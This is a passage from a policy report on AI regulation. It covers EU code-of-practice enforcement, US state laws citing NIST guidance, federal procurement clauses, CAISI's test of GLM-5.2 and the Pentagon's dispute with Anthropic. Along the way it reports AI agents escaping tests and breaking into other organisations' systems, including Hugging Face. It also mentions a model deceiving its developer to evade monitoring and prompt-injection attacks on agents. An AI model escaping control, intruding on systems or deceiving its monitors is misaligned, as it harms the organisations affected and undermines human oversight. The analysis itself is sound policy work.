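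The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. As of early December there was no formal proceeding, no finding against any provider of a general-purpose model, and no fine, although some newspapers had been calling the matter an investigation since October.

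### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

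This answer is awkward because a company has to assess the risks of a test before running it, but on the official's reading it would find out only afterwards whether the law had required it to. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which explicitly includes risks from a model's development. The exemption is probably strongest for a prototype that a company never planned to sell, like one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. It is weaker for a test of a model that customers could already use, because that model was on the market even while the company was testing it.

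The code adds no legal obligations to the Act, so it will not fill the gap if the courts agree with the companies. The Commission could still ask signatories why they had not followed the code, but it would need another law to punish them.

### Too heavy, too weak, or not really voluntary

Companies have complained for years that EU digital rules are too burdensome, and the code adds about 40 pages on safety alone. The Commission replies that signing reduces the burden, because a company with an accepted method does not have to invent and defend its own. This is convincing for a provider that intends to comply anyway, but less so for one that thinks a much cheaper method would satisfy the Act, which is roughly Meta's position. Meta is free to test that view, but it risks the Commission disagreeing.

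Others think that companies got too much of what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that large developers had better access than civil society to the experts drafting the code. The experts also dropped large-scale discrimination from the short list of risks that every signatory must assess in depth. It is hard to know how much lobbying contributed to this, because the experts may have decided for themselves that the list was too long. Meta's refusal to sign shows that the industry did not get everything it wanted.

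The complaint that the code is voluntary only in name is partly true. UGGC Avocats reported that the Commission planned stricter controls for companies that did not sign. In November, Virkkunen described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the requirement that outsiders do it comes from the code. If officials use the code to interpret the Act, they may expect most of the same measures from a company that refused to sign.

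But being able to refuse all or part of the code still has some value. Meta can propose a different way to comply with the Act, and xAI could accept the safety measures without the copyright ones. Neither could have done that if the EU had written the whole code into the Act.

The political objection may matter more than any of these. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring threats of retaliation. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had only asked questions, which is a normal start to an enforcement case but gives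 companies little idea of what it will punish.

### Do signatories behave differently?

No study seems to have compared signatories with other companies before and after the code. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks allow a rough comparison. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the five graded companies that had signed the safety chapter averaged 1.6, between a D+ and a C-. The four that had not signed averaged 0.8, about a D-.

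This is weak evidence that signing caused the difference in grades. The three companies with the best grades had all published frameworks more than a year before the code existed. Three of the four non-signatories are Chinese and face different rules at home. The fourth, Meta, got a C-, just below Google DeepMind and well above two signatories, xAI and Mistral.

Judging by changes over time, the approaching laws probably did more than signing the code to improve developers' documents. Meta did not sign, but it was one of the five developers that published fuller documents as legal deadlines approached. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI also explained how its practices fit the code two days before enforcement began.

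Signing the code did not prevent accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed it before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and Meta, which had not signed, disclosed a similar case. A fairer comparison of signatories with non-signatories would count incidents per thousand tests and the days each company took to report them. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for some of these figures, and it could make the comparison if it asked Meta the same questions.

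## American state laws that refer to guidance and standards

The AI Act gives companies in Europe a legal reason to follow a voluntary code. The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states have passed AI laws that refer to voluntary standards or federal guidance. State legislatures rarely have their own AI specialists, so it is convenient for them to refer to an existing text. How much a company gains by following the text varies a lot by state.

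### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and covers every kind of AI, while NIST AI 800-1 covers only the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The framework divides risk management into four functions. The bank in the table is an invented example.

| Function | What it involves | What a bank might do with software that scores loan applications |
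| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Decide who is responsible and what rules apply | Give one executive the power to withdraw the software |
| Map | Work out how people will use the system and whom it could harm | List the kinds of applicant a wrong score would hurt most |
| Measure | Test for those harms | Compare error rates for men and women |
| Manage | Act on the results | Retrain the software or send doubtful cases to a person |

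NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no pass mark. If a bank's software wrongly rejects 4% of male applicants and 6% of female applicants, the bank decides whether the gap is acceptable. This flexibility makes the framework easy for companies to adopt but hard to use as a legal test, because a judge has to decide what counts as following it. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text or images and covers risks such as invented facts and help with weapons.

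### Texas and violations that a company finds itself

Texas gave the profile legal force in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act prohibits a short list of mostly intentional uses, such as building or deploying AI to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that a company cannot fix is between \$80,000 and \$200,000.

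The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* gives a defence to a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

Lawyers have summarised this clause in two ways. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a separate defence. In Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the defence protects only companies that discover the violation themselves. Suppose a manager at a recruitment company secretly sets its software to reject older applicants. The company has a defence on either reading if its own review finds this, but probably only on Greenberg Traurig's reading if the attorney general finds it first.

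The narrower reading fits the text better, because the reference to NIST is in a list of ways to discover a violation. The same list includes feedback from other people and red-team testing, neither of which requires the company to follow a framework. If a company's testers find the biased setting, it therefore has a defence even if the company does not use NIST's framework, which makes the reference to NIST much less valuable than it first appears.

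The defence also applies only when the attorney general sues. It does nothing for a company that faces an ordinary negligence claim.

### What remains of Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's act was more ambitious. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, and it was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to GLACIS (2026), which tracks state legislation. It covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Companies that used these systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could demonstrate this care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

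The act never took effect. xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it, and a federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

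| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme and annual impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Legal benefit for following NIST's framework | Yes | No |
| Duties to inform consumers and keep records | Yes | Yes |

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* confirms that the new law removed the affirmative defences along with the duty of care. Companies lost less than this suggests, because they don't need a defence to a duty that has been removed. The remaining duties carry penalties of up to \$20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A company that spent two years building a NIST programme for Colorado may be better run as a result, but the programme gives it no special protection under the new law.

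### California enforces what developers write

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained an AI model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above \$500 million. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) notes that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The legislature therefore made publication compulsory.

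Each framework has to cover ten topics. The first is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Legislators did not name a standard or require companies to follow one. But a developer has to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary standard becomes binding on a company that promises there to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for each violation.

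For example, a developer might write in its framework that it reports a 95% confidence interval for every test of dangerous capabilities, as NIST suggests. If it then releases a model without the intervals, it has broken its framework and can face a penalty. A rival that wrote only that it "considers NIST guidance where appropriate" risks almost nothing. The act therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, as many already did. It also lets a developer drop a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The \$1 million penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

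Another clause gives federal guidance more direct force. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office may designate "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents" that have reporting standards at least as strict and are intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated federal document instead. It counts as complying with the state's reporting rules while it meets the federal ones, but any failure to meet them violates California law. A developer that chooses this option could therefore be penalized in California for not following federal guidance that carries no federal penalty. The clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to publish a framework.

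The office does not appear to have designated anything yet. The October 2026 practices from CAISSI, the NSA and CISA are an obvious candidate because they specifically cover AI incidents. But reporting to CAISSI and the NSA under those practices is voluntary, and the office would have to decide whether that is "substantially equivalent" to a duty to report within 15 days. The planned federal rule for critical infrastructure has a 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's, but it covers cyber incidents in general, so it may not meet the condition about catastrophic risk.

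California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so most of the summer's break-ins by AI agents would probably not qualify. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt.

### Which standard the auditors apply

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tried to fill this gap with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

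Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. It has useful protections against a lenient audit, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to \$1 million the first time and up to \$3 million after that.

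SB 315's auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is not an AI safety standard. SB 315 does not seem to define "generally accepted auditing standards". The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5391*, a separate bill, defines the term as the American accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. SB 315's auditors will have to adapt those rules to AI models. The rules cover matters like independence, evidence and record-keeping. An auditor can use them to check whether a test took place, but not to judge whether the test was any good.

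The auditor judges the substance by comparing the company's conduct with the Illinois act and the company's own framework. If a framework says that the company will test "in depth" whether each model can help with biological weapons, and the auditor finds that three employees spent two days on it, neither the act nor an accountant's rules will settle whether that was enough. The auditor could use NIST's guidance on measurement to form an opinion, and would probably be wise to, but nobody has to accept that guidance as the test.

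California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations" that can assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards of independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies. It must consider existing standards from government agencies, standards organisations and others, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. California has not chosen a standard yet either, but it has a process for doing so, and the agency will probably consider NIST's documents. Illinois and California would complement each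 other well if Illinois developers hired auditors that California had vetted.

| Law | Outside audit | What the auditor applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Not required | The developer only describes its use of outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | No audit standard |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | General auditing standards, the act and the developer's framework |
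| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary under SB 813; AB 1405 registers auditors | State criteria for auditors, due by 2028 under SB 813 |

### Guidance as evidence of the standard of care

A court can use guidance as evidence of the standard of care even if no statute mentions it. But in an American negligence case, the injured person generally also has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm.

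Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to shut down a hospital's computers, and injured patients sue the developer. Their expert witness tells the jury that a NIST document recommended testing safeguards before release by attacking them, and that other developers did so but this one did not. The developer can reply that the document was voluntary, that it used another method that was just as good, or that the recommended test would not have found the weakness the criminal used. The last argument could win the case even if the jury thinks the developer was careless, because the carelessness would not have caused the harm.

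Breaking a statute is usually more serious than ignoring guidance. In many states, a court can treat violating a safety law as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the law to prevent the kind of accident that occurred.

Following the usual practice does not guarantee that a company will win, either. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not escape liability simply by showing that its competitors skipped the same test.

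Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later put the idea into a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ is the loss it would cause. If a \$3 million test lowers the chance of a \$1 billion accident by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of \$10 million. A court that reasoned this way would expect the company to run the test, whatever the guidance said. The company may reach the opposite conclusion, because it counts only the damages it expects to pay and not the whole loss to the public.

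NIST's framework is also too general to settle most cases, and following it can even create evidence against a company. If the bank in the earlier example measured the gap between men and women, recorded it and did nothing, its own files would prove that it knew. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to measure less, which is bad for safety. The company would do better to fix what it finds, or at least to record a good reason for not doing so.

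Legislators have mostly kept these rules. SB 53 does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under other laws, so a developer that meets all its duties under the act can still lose a negligence suit. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system against an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

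### When a safe harbour pays

A legislature can go further and give companies an advantage in private lawsuits. Ohio did this in 2018 for companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework and then suffer a data breach. If a state did the same for AI, each company would have to decide whether to follow the framework.

- Following it costs \$2 million a year.
- The chance of a lawsuit in any year is 5%.
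- The damages would be \$30 million.
- The defence cuts the company's chance of losing from 50% to 20%.

The expected saving is

$$0.05 \times (0.50 - 0.20) \times \$30\text{ million} = \$0.45\text{ million}.$$

The company would spend \$2 million to save \$0.45 million, so the safe harbour alone does not justify the expense. The next table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed.

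| Number to change | Original value | Value at which following the framework breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | \$2 million | \$0.45 million |
| Yearly chance of a lawsuit | 5% | About 22% |
| Damages | \$30 million | About \$133 million |
| Chance of losing with the defence | 20% | None, since even 0% saves only \$0.75 million |

The last row matters most to legislators because they control the strength of the defence most directly. Without the defence, the company expects to pay \$0.75 million a year in damages (5% of \$30 million, halved because it wins half the time). No protection can save it more than that, so even full immunity would not persuade this company, and it would leave injured people with nothing.

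A developer with hundreds of millions of users may well be above the break-even figure for lawsuits or damages, while a small company that makes scheduling software is probably far below both. The cost of compliance is the easiest number to change, because a company that already does most of the work for another law or a large customer should count only the extra expense. If the extra expense is \$300,000, the same safe harbour leaves the company \$150,000 better off. Safe harbours are therefore most likely to influence companies that already nearly comply.

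The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and any accidents that the framework prevents. Including them would make following the framework more attractive. But some of these benefits would exist without a safe harbour, so they are not an argument for passing one.

In Texas the incentive is weaker still, because the defence covers only the state's penalties. The penalty is \$200,000 for each violation that a company cannot fix, so the company would have to avoid ten such penalties a year to recover \$2 million. Daily penalties could change this, but only for a company that expected a violation to continue.

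### Protection for paperwork

Critics of safe harbours worry that companies will produce documents instead of safer products. The worry is reasonable for the NIST framework, which has no pass mark. Two banks could appoint the same kind of executive, list the same risks and run the same tests, but only one might fix its software. Both could claim to have "substantially" followed the framework, and no official body certifies compliance.

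Texas partly avoids this, at least on the narrower reading, by protecting a company only for violations that it discovers. The clause does not expressly require the company to fix them, but a court might add that condition, since it would be strange to protect a company that found its software rejecting older applicants and kept using it.

A defence would be harder to abuse if it depended on actions an outsider can check. A legislature could protect only companies whose auditor confirmed that they ran specified tests and fixed every serious problem within 90 days. This would cost companies more, so by the calculation above fewer of them would use the defence, and legislators have to weigh that against the reduction in abuse.

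Recently, states have mostly chosen not to offer such a defence. Colorado has repealed its defence, and California chose only to let courts consider an audit as evidence. Of these states, only Texas still has a defence that names a NIST document.

### Laws tied to a document that NIST can rewrite

By referring to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, Texas gives a federal agency some control over its law. NIST could weaken or withdraw the document without consulting Texas. The White House has already told NIST, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. If NIST cut the profile's advice on bias in the same way, a company could ignore bias and still qualify for the Texas defence in a discrimination case.

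Britain's device regulations avoid this problem by referring to a fixed edition of a standard. But AI advice goes out of date quickly, so a fixed edition could soon protect companies for following methods that others have abandoned.

California's reporting clause is a better compromise because a state office decides whether a federal document is strict enough, and must revoke its approval if the document no longer is. Illinois has a similar clause, but a federal document qualifies only if it also requires independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. That requirement probably rules out nearly all voluntary guidance, which can recommend an audit but not require one. The White House Accord would have the same problem, even though its signatories promised to use outside auditors.

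Companies can also choose another recognised framework, which reduces the concern about Texas. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, does not change with the US administration. If NIST weakens its text, careful companies can use a different framework, but careless ones can still use the weaker version.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law could override much of this state law, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. The president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone.

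The Trump administration has pressed to override state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 opposed them, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the White House published a proposal in March 2026. By June neither Congress nor a court had overridden the laws, according to GLACIS, and no federal statute appears to have done so since. Earlier, in July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

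States have reacted differently to federal pressure. The Texas governor signed the state's act while the ban was still under discussion and, in a letter included in the Texas Legislature's copy, instructed state agencies to protect federal funding if Washington prohibits enforcement. Illinois and California both passed new laws after the December order. Colorado retreated, probably partly because of the Justice Department's lawsuit. But its governor had set up a group to revise the act in October 2025, two months before the order, so local opposition mattered too.

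Supporters of a federal override argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different AI laws. This is a fair complaint about laws like those of Texas and Colorado, which regulate different things in different ways, but it is weaker for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A developer can write one framework for all three, report incidents within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, and arrange the audit that only Illinois requires. It does not need three separate safety programmes, although meeting the strictest version of each duty costs more than meeting California's alone.

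States can also reduce duplication themselves. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as compliant if it had a suitable safety protocol and either agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU code or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

The case for a single national law would be much stronger if Congress had written one. Overriding state laws before passing a national one would leave only voluntary testing, the unenforceable Accord and customers' demands as checks on frontier developers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so its protections could disappear without California repealing anything.

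If Congress blocked state AI statutes but left ordinary negligence law alone, an injured person could still show a jury what NIST had recommended. If Congress blocked negligence lawsuits too, companies would lose one of their main financial reasons to follow the guidance.

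## Government purchasing and insurance as incentives

Government agencies can use their contracts to make suppliers follow voluntary guidance, and insurers can apply similar pressure when a company asks for cover.

### From advice to a contract term

Suppose a tax agency wants a chatbot to answer questions from the public. NIST advises testers to report how they ran a benchmark and how uncertain the score is, but a supplier can ignore this advice. The agency can make it an obligation in five steps. The middle column is an invented example.

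| Step | What the tax agency does | Nearest federal equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Guidance | Reads NIST's advice on benchmarks | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its drafts on testing |
| 2. Purchasing policy | Decides to buy only chatbots with properly reported test results | Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) |
| 3. Contract clause | Requires the supplier to test each new version on 500 tax questions and report the score with its margin of error | A clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) |
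| 4. Evidence | Checks the results and repeats some of the tests | Signed statements, security authorisations and audits |
| 5. Breach | Warns the supplier, then ends the contract | Termination and, in serious cases, a ban on future contracts |

The third step takes the most care, because if the contract only requires the supplier to "follow NIST guidance", the two sides can argue about what that means, as they could over the Texas defence. The fourth step needs someone at the agency who can tell a good test report from a bad one.

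The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to buy and use AI. Its memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 covers purchasing. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that one aim of the memorandum is to stop agencies from becoming dependent on a single supplier. In a companion memorandum, M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to test AI before they use it for high-impact purposes. Both are instructions to agencies, so they affect a supplier only when an agency writes a matching term into a contract.

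The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other agencies can use. In August 2025 it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to a catalogue open to federal, state and local governments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. A clause that GSA puts in its contracts can therefore apply to many government buyers.

### The federal clause for language models

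GSA's current clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor that only uses a chatbot in its own back office. Legal 500 and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe these duties, among others:

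- Give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model.
- Report an incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, and send daily updates until it is over.
- Give officials reasonable means to oversee the model and intervene, including a summary of the recorded steps when it works as an agent.
- Disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request.
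- Keep government data out of training unless the contract allows it.

These are sensible terms for a customer worried about its data, but none of them would make a developer test whether its models can help with weapons or publish a safety framework. The clause makes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework part of a binding contract, but only uses its list of tasks, such as design and deployment, to determine which subcontractors have to accept the terms. A supplier could meet those terms without carrying out the framework's four functions.

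The incident rule is also narrow. It covers models that the contractor uses for the contract. Unless government data was at risk, it probably would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

Contractors have to check the subcontractors that handle government data, and can use signed statements, audits or certificates from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Signed statements are easy to produce, but under the False Claims Act the government can recover three times its losses from a supplier that knowingly lies in one to get paid. A developer that breaks a promise in its own safety framework usually faces no comparable penalty.

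Standard federal terms already let the government end a contract for a serious breach. According to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), GSA's June draft of the clause would also have let the government suspend the AI system and charge the supplier for removing it, although the supplier would have had a chance to fix the problem before termination. Repeated failures can lead to debarment, a general ban on federal contracts. Under the procedure in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, the company has 30 days to respond before officials decide.

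Much of this pressure falls on companies that don't control the model. If a small firm sells the tax agency a chatbot built on Gemini, the firm must give notice of model changes, but only Google knows when it plans to make them. The firm can ask for the same notice in its contract with Google. Google has little reason to change its release schedule for one small customer, though it might for hundreds.

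### Help from CAISI in judging the evidence

In 2026 GSA and CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding on evaluating AI systems for government use. FedScoop reported that CAISI is to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and that GSA and CAISI planned guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST announced that they also planned guidance on testing a system before an agency adopts it and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards.

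USAi is a GSA platform where agencies can try out models from several companies. Fifteen pilot agencies were using it and others were waiting to join, according to GSA budget documents cited in GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

This could help a lot with the fourth step. A model with an excellent science score may still give bad tax advice, and few agencies have staff who know how to test for this. Shared methods would also save suppliers from answering a different questionnaire for every agency.

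But an agency mainly tests for problems that would affect it directly. A tax agency, for example, has good reason to check whether a chatbot gets deductions right, but almost no reason to check whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. The partnership will probably do more for reliability and data security than for the dangers CAISI's mandate emphasises, unless GSA requires tests for those dangers before listing a product in its catalogue.

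### What CAISI measured in GLM-5.2

Published test results can influence buyers even without a contract clause. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. NIST published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, even though officials had reportedly told CAISI a month earlier to stop publishing assessments.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The table lists some of the scores, in percent.

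| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Exploiting known flaws in Chrome's code (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

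The gap is small on science questions and large on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that models could not have seen in training. A buyer who read only Z.ai's announcement would have expected the model to code better than it did on CAISI's test.

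The safety results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on real software. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it when it worked as an agent with email and documents. All of these results understate the possible misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

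CAISI ran the tests on its own servers, so a customer of Z.ai's online service might see different behaviour. It measured the American models' capabilities on versions without some of the safeguards that ordinary customers get. An agency that bought Opus 4.8 to look for flaws in its own software might therefore find that the model refuses some of the tasks it scored well on.

CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2 is evidence that it does not mark down Chinese competitors, which readers may suspect because it has a mandate to support American developers. In November 2025, it also found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release.

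The report summarises GLM-5.2's strengths and weaknesses without recommending for or against buying it. Its publication does not show that any agency changed its plans. A purchasing record citing the report would be the best evidence of that. Federal buyers may consider the model's origin before its scores. Under GSA's clause, contractors are to maximise their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States. The clause partly relaxes its foreign-origin terms for fully open models by not requiring contractors to pass those terms on to the models' suppliers, but this applies to GLM-5.2 only if it meets GSA's definition of a fully open model.

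### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use purchasing for aims that have little to do with safety. GSA's first draft clause, from March 2026, would have banned foreign AI components and required models to follow "Unbiased AI Principles". It would also have stopped contractors from refusing certain tasks because of their own policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). After industry criticism, GSA turned the ban on foreign components into a preference and replaced the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

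Two days before GSA issued that draft, the Defense Department had told Anthropic that the company was a supply chain risk. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the department began using Claude in March 2025, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that it signed a \$200 million contract with the company that July. In September 2025 the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in its court petition that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

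The department made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The department unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out | A supplier can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motives |
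| Effect | The court permanently blocked this designation | This designation remains in force |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported the first ruling. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) explains that after the second ruling, contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

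The department argues that a military cannot depend on software whose maker may stop it from doing a lawful task. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude in this way. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it, and that Claude had reportedly refused some government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

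Anthropic replies that Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign suppliers, and that the department skipped the required notice and punished the company for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

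The department's need for predictable software is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude, because they can plan around two restrictions that Anthropic openly states. A secret restriction would be much more dangerous, and a company that sees Anthropic punished for candour has less reason to disclose one.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

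The dispute matters for safety guidance because NIST's own draft on misuse advises developers to plan safeguards, and limits on how customers may use a model are one such safeguard. In the condition $C < R + F + D$, $R$ is usually positive because careful suppliers attract customers. Here it was negative because Anthropic lost a large customer by keeping two restrictions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same reading of the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

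### What an insurer can ask for

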